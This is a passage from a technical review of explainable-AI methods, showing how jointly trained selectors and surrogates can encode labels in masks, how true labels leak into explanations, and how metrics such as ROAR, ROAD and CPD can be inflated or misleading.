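Liu and colleagues use the example against the information bottleneck, an objective that rewards visible values for carrying information about Y and penalises them for carrying information about the series. They call the signalling mask an optimal solution for long series. But a fixed mask that always shows the fourth value does at least as well, because it gives Y without error and reveals only one bit about the series. With ten values, the signal carries about 0.98 bits about Y, slightly less than the fixed mask's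 full bit. Each mask shows one value, so penalising the number of visible values would not separate them either. The example shows that a worthless explanation can score highly, but not that training would select it over a good one.

### Why a sparsity penalty can reward encoding

Training starts to favor a code when the honest explanation needs more features than the code does. This happens in the ten-value example if we redefine Y as 1 when the product of the second, fifth and seventh values is positive. Any two of these values reveal nothing about Y, because the third can still make the product positive or negative, so an honest mask must show all three.

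A code needs far less. The selector can compute the product, show one arbitrary value when Y is 1, and show nothing when Y is 0. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per visible value, the average scores are:

| Mask | Average log-probability | Average penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, three values | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Honest, two values or fewer | −0.69 | up to 0.20 | −0.69 or lower |
| Code, one value or none | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

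Increasing the penalty widens the code's advantage. At λ = 0.3, the honest mask with three values scores −0.90, which is worse than showing nothing and guessing, while the code scores −0.15. Researchers add the penalty because short explanations are easier to read. Among honest masks, it favours the shortest one that predicts well, but it also favours any code that is even shorter.

A fixed limit has a similar effect. If the user of L2X sets k to 2 in this example, the surrogate has to guess the class from a mask that doesn't encode it, but a code can still convey the class. Users also tend to look for the smallest k that keeps accuracy high, as Jethani and colleagues did when they tuned the methods on images. If a code gives high accuracy at k = 1, this search will select it.

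The proof about a single feature does not cover TimeX, because TimeX's sparsity loss at its published setting does not grow with the number of visible features. That loss is still lower for a mask that passes the answer to the surrogate in a short code than for a mask that shows the features behind the prediction.

### Features that decide which rule applies

Encoding can also produce partly correct explanations, in which every visible feature is relevant but the mask leaves out a feature that determines how the others are used.

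Jethani and colleagues give an example with eleven features. If feature 11 is zero or above, the label depends on features 1 to 8, and if it is negative, the label depends on features 4 to 10. They call feature 11 a control flow feature, after the term for branching in computer programs. It matters for every input, so a complete explanation would always include it.

A jointly trained selector can leave feature 11 out of the mask. It uses the value of feature 11 to choose whether to show features 1 to 8 or features 4 to 10, and the surrogate applies the rule that matches the visible set. Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favors this solution whenever the label follows a decision tree and each branch ends in a different set of features.

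The proof compares two selectors. One shows every feature on the path through the tree, including the control flow features, which decide the branch. The other shows only the features at the end of the path. Both let the surrogate predict as well as possible, so their log-probabilities are equal. The second selector scores higher because it shows fewer features and so has a smaller penalty. In the example, it shows seven or eight features instead of eight or nine. The proof does not rule out even shorter masks, such as those that encode probabilities.

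They suggest that medical records contain many such features. Doctors test patients with chest pain for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging should inform the estimate of the patient's risk of dying, while a chest X-ray might be more useful after a normal result. Such an explainer would show the imaging for some patients and the X-ray for others, but never the troponin. Each explanation would look sensible to a doctor, so the omission would be harder to notice than if the explanation were a single arbitrary pixel.

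### Features that matter only through a threshold

One of these proofs requires at least as many features as classes, so it doesn't cover predictions of a continuous quantity. The other requires each branch to use a different set of features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) removes both restrictions for "switch features", which affect the outcome only through the range they fall in.

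One of their examples is a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is 20°C or above. The temperature matters only because it determines which drinks count. The selector can therefore hide the temperature on every warm day and show it on every cold day. The surrogate learns to treat a hidden temperature as "20°C or above", and its predictions stay just as good.

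This code works even when both branches use the same features. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ when x₃ is negative and x₁ − x₂ otherwise. The surrogate needs x₁ and x₂ in both cases, so whether they are visible doesn't reveal which rule applies. But if the selector hides x₃ only when it is negative, the surrogate can learn to add x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is hidden.

The general proof starts from the honest selector, which always shows the switch feature, and changes it for one range of that feature's values. Within that range, the new selector hides the feature. When the feature is hidden, the new surrogate predicts as if its value were in that range. The predictions stay the same because the outcome depends only on the range, but the mask shows one fewer feature. Nothing changes outside the range, so the new pair scores better by λ times the probability that the value falls in the range.

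The selector hides the feature most often if it does so whenever the value is in the most common range. If 90% of chest-pain patients have a normal troponin level, and all that matters is whether the level is normal, a code can hide troponin for that 90%. When the two ranges are equally likely, it can hide the feature half the time. Ellinson and colleagues stress that these figures show only that such a code exists. Training might never find it, or might find another code that hides the feature even more often.

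Experiments confirm that the omissions occur, but not always as often as the proofs suggest. Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets in which the sign of one feature, the control flow feature, determined which of two rules applied, and each rule used separate features. By their proof, the best-scoring selector should never show the control flow feature. INVASE showed it in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%. The paper attributes INVASE's figures to incomplete training and L2X's to the fixed k, which sometimes left spare places in the mask for the control flow feature.

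Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test with 20 runs on each of three datasets of the same design. INVASE showed the switch feature about 51% of the time, close to the 50% that their construction predicts. Their own method, which replaces hidden values with random draws, had a median of 100%. INVASE found nearly all the other relevant features. When they corrected only its failures to show the switch feature, the share of relevant features it found rose from between 83% and 90% to more than 99% on every dataset. This is good evidence of encoding, because an explainer that was just inaccurate would have missed other features too.

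The result for L2X, about 58%, is harder to interpret. L2X had to show five of the eleven features, so a random choice would have included the switch feature 45% of the time. It also found only about half of the relevant features overall, which suggests that it had trained poorly rather than learned this code.

INVASE can also omit the switch feature much more often than the 50% that the construction guarantees. When Ellinson and colleagues introduced a correlation of 0.1 between the features, INVASE included the switch feature only 6% of the time, averaged over one run on each dataset. With so few runs, this could be an accident of training, but it is close to the complete omission that Jethani and colleagues' proof predicts.

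## Does matching the black box's outputs keep the true label out?

The true label can reach an explanation even if the mask doesn't encode it. The surrogate may be trained to predict Y instead of f(X). Many explainers also require the user to specify which class to explain, and users sometimes specify the true label.

### One feature that f uses and one that it ignores

Suppose the hospital reduces each recording to two yes-or-no features. Feature A is whether the first five readings are raised, and feature B is whether there is a spike at readings 40 to 52. Half of the patients have an arrhythmia. Among both sick and healthy patients, A matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases and B in 90%, and their errors are independent. The black box f uses only A. It outputs an arrhythmia probability of 0.8 when the first five readings are raised and 0.2 when they are not.

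Out of 100 typical recordings, the features match the diagnosis this often:

| | B matches Y | B does not match Y |
|---|---|---|
| A matches Y | 72 | 8 |
| A does not match Y | 18 | 2 |

A surrogate that sees both features and trains on Y should follow B when A and B disagree, because B is right in 18 of those 26 recordings. The surrogate is then 90% accurate, ten points better than f, but it agrees with f only in the 72 + 2 = 74 recordings where A and B agree. It also hides 18 of f's 20 mistakes by correcting them.

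The mask also selects the wrong feature. If it always shows the same single feature, the average log-probability of the diagnosis is −0.33 with B and −0.50 with A. Showing both improves it only to −0.25, so with any penalty above about 0.07 per visible feature, the mask shows only B. The explanation then shows the spike, which f does not use.

Training the surrogate on f(X) fixes this. A alone is enough to reproduce f's output exactly, while B alone gives f's class only 74% of the time. The mask therefore shows A, and the surrogate has 100% fidelity and the same 80% accuracy as f.

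B can still get some credit if the explainer scores features instead of choosing one. Many explainers use Shapley values, which average the change in output from adding a feature over every possible order of adding the features. For a patient with both the raised readings and the spike, the ideal surrogate outputs f's average, 0.5, when no features are visible, 0.8 when only A is visible, and 0.644 when only B is visible, because a spike makes raised readings more likely. A raises the output by 0.3 if added first and by 0.156 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.228. B's is 0.072, about a quarter of the total, although f never uses B. Chen and colleagues described this problem with correlated features, and changing the target does not solve it.

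### Losses that mix the two targets

Some training losses use both targets. They are common in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher", usually so that a small model can replace a large one. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the usual loss as

L = α L_true + (1 − α) L_match

L_true is the cross-entropy with the true label, L_match is the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities f(x), and α sets the balance between them. If we ignore the temperature setting that softens the probabilities, the ideal student outputs a weighted average of the two targets, α p(Y | x) + (1 − α) f(x).

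With α = 0.5, a surrogate for the hospital's f would give a patient with raised readings a 0.89 probability of arrhythmia if there is a spike and 0.55 if not, while f gives 0.80 either way. The surrogate's class always matches f's, so its fidelity is 100% by the usual count, even though B now shifts its output by 0.33. Once α exceeds about 0.61, the surrogate follows B whenever the features disagree, and its fidelity drops to 74%. A mask limited to one feature switches from A to B at the same α.

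Comparing probabilities instead of classes would reveal the problem earlier. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) takes the average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the black box's, and divides it by the same quantity for a simple reference, such as a constant prediction. Target-Model Skill is one minus this ratio, so it is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a surrogate that is only as close to the black box as the reference is. With a constant prediction of 0.5 as the reference, the mixed surrogate scores 0.76. A surrogate trained on Y with only B as input scores −0.50, worse than the constant, even though it agrees with f's class 74% of the time.

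A surrogate can match the black box well on average over many inputs and still match it poorly near the input being explained. Burger fitted simple surrogates around 50 points near a network's decision boundary. The surrogates' mean skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.258 close to the points.

Stanton and colleagues set α, the weight on the true labels, to zero in their main experiments so that the labels would not confound the results, and tested other values separately. When the teacher was a single network with the student's architecture, adding true labels improved the student's accuracy but did not consistently improve its agreement with the teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged), α = 0.1 helped slightly, but most of the values they tried reduced both accuracy and agreement.

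### When f's outputs are almost the labels

Training on f(X) keeps Y out only to the extent that the two differ. A large network can correctly predict nearly every label in its training data. Stanton and colleagues report that their ResNet-56 networks reached almost 100% accuracy, with high confidence, on the training images of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On those images, the networks' outputs nearly match the true labels.

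This could matter for an explainer that trains on the same data as f. Suppose f relies on A for new patients but has memorised its training patients' diagnoses from noise in their recordings, so f(X) equals Y for those patients. A surrogate that sees only a small part of each recording may be unable to use the noise, and its best remaining way to predict f(X) would be to rely on B. The surrogate would then be fitting the true label, even though Y does not appear in its loss.

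An experiment by Stanton and colleagues fits this account. They split the CIFAR-100 training images into halves, trained teachers on one half, and trained students on the teachers' outputs alone. Students that used the teachers' half were more accurate on test images than students that used the other half, but agreed less with their teachers. The difference in agreement was small, though, and even the best students matched their teachers on only about 85% of test images, so most of the disagreement must have had another cause.

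### A code for f's prediction

Matching f(X) also does not prevent encoding. Suppose a selector and surrogate train together to predict f's class from A and B. The selector can show B when the first readings are raised and show nothing when they are not. The surrogate then recovers f's class every time from whether B is visible, so fidelity is 100%. With a penalty of 0.1 per visible feature, this code scores −0.05 on average, while the correct mask, which always shows A, scores −0.10. No true label is involved, and the explanation never shows A, the one feature f uses. TimeX's label consistency loss is open to the same kind of code.

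### Accuracy and fidelity come apart in distillation

Distillation is a good test of how closely one network can copy another when the true label plays no part. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could copy it perfectly by having the same weights. Stanton and colleagues got more than 99% agreement from a small network on handwritten digits. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even with the most synthetic training images they tried. Adding these images raised the student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it fails to copy the teacher exactly.

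They found similar gaps on ImageNet and on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative:

| Data | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

The first ImageNet student is within half a point of its teacher's accuracy but disagrees with it on about one image in seven.

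Even these agreement figures may overstate how much the students learned from their particular teachers. Two models with accuracies of 95% and 75% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with one that had learned from a different, independently trained teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first student did. The 74% agreement in the hospital example arises the same way, because f and the surrogate both track the diagnosis.

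The main obstacle was optimisation, as students often failed to match their teachers even on the data used for distillation. When Stanton and colleagues started a smaller network, ResNet-20, from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it reached almost 100% agreement on the training data if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%. At 25% or less, it settled on a worse solution. TimeX's surrogate similarly starts with a copied encoder, but the result may not carry over to training on masked series.

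Distilled language models can also perform well without closely matching their teachers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. On each of six sets of mathematics problems, a student's performance correlated negatively with its agreement with the teacher (−0.09 to −0.63), though only two of the correlations were statistically significant.

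A surrogate can also be faithful to the black box but predict the true label poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%, and the network explained 87%. One should expect this when a simple model uses its limited flexibility to copy another model.

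### One model for the scores and another for the outcomes

The hospital example has a close counterpart in real data. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) audits risk scores by training two transparent models on the same people and features. The "mimic model" is trained to predict the black box's scores, and the "outcome model" is trained to predict the actual outcomes. Both are sums of curves, one for each feature and sometimes one for each pair of features, so any feature's contribution can be compared directly between the two models.

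They first tested the method on a score with a known formula. The score rated how likely a person stopped by the New York police was to have a weapon, giving 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

The Chicago police published data behind a score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features, but the police said the score used only eight. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which include race and sex. The outcome model did use them, because they help to predict shootings. An explanation based on the outcome model would therefore have wrongly implied that the police score relied on race and sex, which it did not, at least directly. Both models were of the same type and used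 the same people and features, so the training target most likely explains the difference.

True outcomes did have a small role in the Chicago mimic model. Tan and colleagues first rescaled the police scores with a curve fitted to the outcomes, to put the two models on a comparable scale. The curve can stretch or compress the scores but cannot give different values to two people with the same score, so it could not have brought in a feature that the score ignored.

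Matching the scores worked less well for COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The mimic model assigned a low risk to people aged 18 and 19, whereas the outcome model assigned the highest risk to the young. Gender also had opposite effects in the two models. But every mimic model had a typical error of at least about 2 points on the 10-point scale, and even random forests, which are more flexible, did no better.

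Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked features that COMPAS uses. If such a feature also predicts reoffending, both models should make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. A surrogate may attribute the effects of missing inputs to features that correlate with them, even if its target is the black box's score. The COMPAS findings are therefore weaker evidence about the black box than the Chicago findings.

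### What surrogate explainers train on now

Training surrogates on the black box's outputs is standard practice outside the methods that train a selector and surrogate together. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how methods for fitting decision trees and rule lists can produce surrogates when the black box's outputs replace the true labels. Evaluations mostly use the black box's outputs too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to measure explanation quality, cites 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, but notes that one of them allows true labels as the reference for fidelity within each class.

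*MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato et al., 2025) explains time-series classifiers by finding small changes to a series that would change its predicted class. It runs the black box on a training set, converts each series into counts of short patterns, and trains a surrogate to predict the black box's classes from the counts. It uses the surrogate to choose which pattern to replace, and repeats this until the black box's prediction changes. An unfaithful surrogate could cause unnecessary changes, but it could not make an unsuccessful change look successful, because the final check uses the black box's own prediction.

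Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, rely more heavily on their surrogate, a model made of decision trees that they train to copy a large ensemble's sales forecasts for 70 Walmart store departments. They compute Shapley values for this copy. To test the method, they added an artificial feature with a known effect and retrained the surrogate. The Shapley values had a correlation of 0.961 with the known effect.

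That is good evidence that their method can recover an effect the surrogate has learned, but weaker evidence about whether the surrogate uses the same information as the ensemble. They deliberately gave the surrogate different features, chosen to be easy to interpret, so it may reproduce a forecast from inputs the ensemble never received. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, finds that models whose predictions agree do not necessarily rely on the same inputs.

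### Asking about the true class

Even an explainer that never trains on Y can receive it from the user. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call a method class-dependent if its feature scores depend on which class the user asks about. Most popular methods are class-dependent, including SHAP and LIME, which measure the effect of hiding features, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside an image network. For the same heartbeat recording, such a method can give different scores for "arrhythmia" and "normal". If researchers always ask about the correct diagnosis, the choice of features can reveal information about Y that the recording does not contain.

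Their first lemma proves that this can happen. For some data and some class-dependent method, the highest-scoring features predict the true label better, on average, than the full input does:

E[log p(y | x_top(x, y))] > E[log p(y | x)]

Here x_top(x, y) stands for the features that score highest when the user asks about the true class y.

The proof uses two features. The first, x₁, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the second, x₂, is always 0.5. The probability that Y is 1 is their average. The method shows only one feature, choosing x₁ if it supports the true class and x₂ otherwise. If x₁ is 0.1 and Y is 1, the full input gives class 1 a probability of 0.30, but the method shows only the uninformative x₂, which raises the probability to 0.50. If x₁ is 0.9 and Y is 1, the method shows x₁, and the probability is 0.70 with or without x₂. Hiding a feature therefore never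 lowers the true class's probability and sometimes raises it. The average log-probability of the true class rises from −0.65 to −0.55, although the method has only removed information from the input.

In a hospital, this leakage could make a surprising outcome look predictable. *Don't be fooled* describes a hypothetical discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note implies a 55% chance of readmission. If the patient did return and the explanation for "readmitted" omits "denies", leaving "chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

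The second lemma proves that if a method's scores depend only on x, its highest-scoring features cannot carry more information about Y than the full input does. The method's choice of features is a function of x, and processing x cannot add information about Y.

This guarantee does not cover encoding. The selectors of L2X and INVASE also read only x, so they satisfy the lemma but can still encode the label. Better performance on the masked input than on the full input is therefore a sign of one particular leak, but a mask without this sign may still have other leaks.

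### Asking about the predicted class

The obvious remedy is to ask about the class the model predicts. The prediction is a function of x, so the second lemma applies and the true label stays out. This is also the more natural question for someone who wants to explain f.

The third lemma identifies a remaining problem. For some inputs, the visible features can make the predicted class look more likely than the full input does. The proof uses three classes and two features, each 0 or 1. Class 1 has a probability of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0.5 otherwise, so the model always predicts it. The method shows x₁ if x₁ is 1 and x₂ if it is not:

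| x₁, x₂ | Share of inputs | Probability of class 1, full input | Visible feature | Probability of class 1, visible feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.50 | x₁ | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 1.00 | x₁ | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.50 | x₂ | 0.50 |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 0.50 | x₂ | 0.90 |

In the last row, a reader of the explanation would be 90% confident in a class that is no better than a coin toss.

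To avoid this, *Don't be fooled* proposes "distribution-aware" methods, which try to keep the probabilities of all the classes close to those from the full input. Its two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, give each set S of visible features the value

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the value is zero if the visible features give the same probabilities as the full input, and negative otherwise. A feature's score is its Shapley value for v. SHAP-KL estimates the scores separately for each input, while FastSHAP-KL trains a network that outputs them in one pass.

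The formula reverses the ranking of x₁ and x₂ in the last row of the table. Ordinary Shapley values for class 1 are −0.30 for x₁ and +0.10 for x₂, so a method that shows the highest-scoring feature shows x₂, which suggests a probability of 0.90. With v as defined above, the values are about +0.30 for x₁ and −0.21 for x₂, so the method shows x₁, which gives the correct probability of 0.50.

### Ten methods on clinical data

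In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on medical data. The tasks were to detect a conduction fault in heart recordings, grade eye disease in photographs of the retina, and predict from discharge summaries whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They gave a surrogate the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10% and so on of each input, and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the true label. They had trained the surrogate on randomly masked inputs, so it could not have learned a code from any of the explainers.

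On all three datasets, when class-dependent methods were used to explain the true class, many of them selected subsets of features from which the surrogate predicted better than it did from the full input. With SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, performance generally stayed at or below the full-input level. Each slightly exceeded that level in one case, which the second lemma rules out for an ideal surrogate, so these excesses must come from the surrogate's own errors. The class-dependent methods exceeded it by more, which suggests that leakage caused most of their excess. This comparison is a useful control, though the surrogate's errors could differ between the sets of features that different methods choose.

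Asking about the predicted class gave much more mixed results. The scores below are average log-probabilities of the true label over all sizes of visible set, so values closer to zero are better:

| Method | Type | Heart recordings | Retinas | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
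| REAL-X | distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| SHAP-S | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP | class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
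| SmoothGrad | class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

The fairest comparisons are SHAP-KL with SHAP-S and FastSHAP-KL with FastSHAP, because the methods in each pair differ mainly in their value function. In both pairs, the distribution-aware (KL) version did better on heart recordings and retinal images and slightly worse on discharge summaries. All eight methods scored between −0.614 and −0.635 on the summaries, where guessing would score about −0.69, so that test hardly separates them. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461.

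Distribution-aware methods did not always give good explanations. REAL-X, an earlier method by Jethani and colleagues, scored best on heart recordings but among the worst on retinas. Grad-CAM scored almost as well as REAL-X on heart recordings. The case against asking about the true class is therefore much stronger than the case for using any particular method to explain the predicted class.

Class-dependent methods are also safe when the user asks about the same class for every input. If a cardiologist always asks which readings raise the probability of arrhythmia, the question reveals nothing about any patient's diagnosis. *Don't be fooled* recommends this for tasks such as finding which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing.

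The true label can still leak into SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL through the surrogate's training target. Both probabilities in their formula come from the surrogate, whose stated target is Y instead of f(X). Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath compared the surrogate with the original model on full inputs. The AUCs were 0.997 for both on heart recordings, 0.951 and 0.947 on retinas, and 0.774 and 0.775 on discharge summaries. These figures measure how well each model predicts the label, not how often the two agree. A hospital that wanted to explain its own f with SHAP-KL would need to train the surrogate on f's outputs and measure how closely it matches f.

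## Which measures of explanation quality can leakage inflate?

Researchers often also use a surrogate's performance on masked inputs to score the explanations, and leakage directly raises that score. Other scores rely on a newly trained model, the unchanged black box, a list of correct features or human judges. The effects of encoding and of training on the true label vary across these scores, so the same explanation can do very well on one and badly on another.

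### The surrogate's own accuracy and fidelity

The simplest score is how often the surrogate, given masked test recordings, matches the true label (accuracy) or f's prediction (fidelity). Encoding raises both, and L2X reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel this way. Using fresh test recordings does not remove the inflation, because the selector applies the same code to them. Training on Y raises accuracy but tends to lower fidelity.

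### Retraining on masked inputs

In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", Hooker and colleagues use a predictor that never trained alongside the selector, which might seem safer. They rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train networks from scratch on the altered images. The more test accuracy falls, the better the explanation scores. By this measure, the three basic methods they tested, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Other researchers reverse the test, keeping the top features and expecting accuracy to stay high.

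The new network is trained separately from the selector, but on the selector's masks. Jethani and colleagues point out that it can therefore learn any code the masks contain. If the selector shows reading 1 only for arrhythmias, the new network can reach 100% accuracy.

Encoding raises the score only when the test keeps the top features. When the test removes them, the missing reading reveals the class, so accuracy stays high and the explanation appears to have missed the important features. ROAR in its original form removes the top features, so encoding does not inflate its scores. However, ROAR can penalise good explanations. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of detecting whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, but after those pixels are removed,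 a retrained network can still infer the side from the position of the hole.

### What the shape of a mask reveals

Rong and colleagues split the information available to a retrained network into parts:

I(x′; Y) = I(Y; x′ | M) + I(Y; M) − I(Y; M | x′)

Here M is the mask and x′ is the masked input with its gaps filled. The left side is the amount of information x′ contains about the class, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the remaining values add once the mask is known, and I(Y; M) is the information in the mask alone. The last term subtracts any information about the class that the mask would add to x′. If the filler is easy to recognise, the mask can be recovered from x′ and this term is zero. For the code that shows reading 1 for arrhythmias only, with half the patients ill, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of it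 from the mask.

Rong and colleagues measured how much the mask alone contributes to accuracy by training a network on masks without pixel values, for eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. Accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% on whole images. When a constant colour replaced the removed pixels, a small network could also distinguish filled pixels from real ones almost without error.

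None of the eight methods trains a selector or a surrogate. Their masks presumably reveal the class because they follow the outline of the object, as a good explanation might. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the visible values matter, and it cannot distinguish a mask that outlines the object from one whose pattern is a code for the class.

To fix this, they make the hidden pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. With constant filler, hiding the top-ranked pixels first and hiding the bottom-ranked pixels first gave rankings of the eight methods with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filler, the correlation rose to 0.61. Among four variants of integrated gradients, one had come last in the first test and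 first in the second, but with the new filler it came first in both.

Hiding the holes would not expose the ten-value code, in which the selector shows a high value for class 0 and a low one for class 1. If the selector breaks ties the same way for both classes, each position is as likely to be shown for class 0 as for class 1, so I(Y; M) is zero. The formula then counts the code's 0.98 bits as information from the visible values.

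The shape of a mask can also affect the score without revealing the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two random ways of removing 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither mask contains information about a model, yet the rectangle would score far higher on ROAR.

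Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps of real explainers. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet one kind improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. For ROAD ("remove and debias"), the test that Rong and colleagues built on their new filler, the counts were 76 and 78. Blurring could make a noisy map more useful by averaging out errors, so the random rectangles are better evidence. Song and colleagues tested only images, but a time-series explainer that favours continuous stretches, as TimeX does, might gain similarly.

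Retraining may also make scores less stable. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports wider confidence intervals for Recursive ROAR than for its own test, which needs no retraining for each explanation. Recursive ROAR is a version of ROAR that recomputes importance after each removal, and the paper suggests that leakage of the true label makes its curve oscillate. As with TimeX's wider error bars, the comparison did not isolate leakage as the cause.

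### Occlusion scored by the unchanged black box

An occlusion test hides features and measures how the output of f itself changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. Suppose f gives a recording a 0.90 probability of arrhythmia, which falls to 0.30 without the top features, readings 40 to 52, and to 0.85 with only those readings. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better).

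A code shared by the selector and surrogate does not raise these scores, because f never learned it. A selector trained directly against f can still exploit f's odd responses to blanked-out inputs. The true label can also affect the scores if researchers measure f's accuracy instead of the change in its output. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) objects that measuring accuracy shifts the explanation from the model to the data. If f has learned a misleading pattern, hiding that pattern can improve f's accuracy, which makes an explanation that correctly identifies the pattern look wrong.

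They also found a problem with hiding many points at once. Suppose one reading raises the probability of arrhythmia by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. If their effects simply add up, hiding both changes nothing, while hiding two minor readings that each raise it by 0.05 changes it by 0.1. The test then prefers the minor pair. Jang and colleagues instead hide the points one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and add up the changes:

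CPD = Σ ‖f(x_k) − f(x_{k+1})‖₁

CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference, and x_k is the series without its k highest-ranked points. The norm adds the changes in all class probabilities, so with two classes the important pair scores 1.2 and the minor pair 0.2.

The choice of score made a large difference when they explained predictions of death from intensive-care records:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after hiding the top 10% of points (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
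|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed effect | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size of effect | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Ranking points by signed effect scores much better when the points are removed together, and ranking them by size of effect scores better when they are removed one after another. TimeX++ scores poorly either way. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer can inflate CPD by alternating points that push the prediction up with points that push it down.

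Correlated or redundant features cause further errors. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects heart attacks mainly from a raised segment of the heartbeat. A lowered segment often appears in the opposite leads at the same time. Either segment alone may preserve the prediction, but the prediction changes only when the raised one is hidden. Ma, Shi and colleagues therefore also test for necessity, defined as the probability that hiding the marked segment changes the prediction, given that the segment alone preserves it.

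Necessity tests fail when either of two features is enough for the prediction. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) studied explanations of graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected nodes such as molecules. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a case from that work in which a class can depend on the presence of motif A or motif B, where a motif is a small pattern of connections. If a graph contains both, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, although the model uses both.

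### When f marks down a good explanation

Scoring with the unchanged black box f can also cause the opposite error, a poor score for a correct explanation. Even if a mask shows exactly the readings that f used, f may change its answer because the blanks are unfamiliar. A surrogate trained on masked inputs would avoid this, so a gap between its score and f's does not by itself prove leakage.

When the test removes the top features, the same unfamiliarity can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, but when they retrained the model, it held until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

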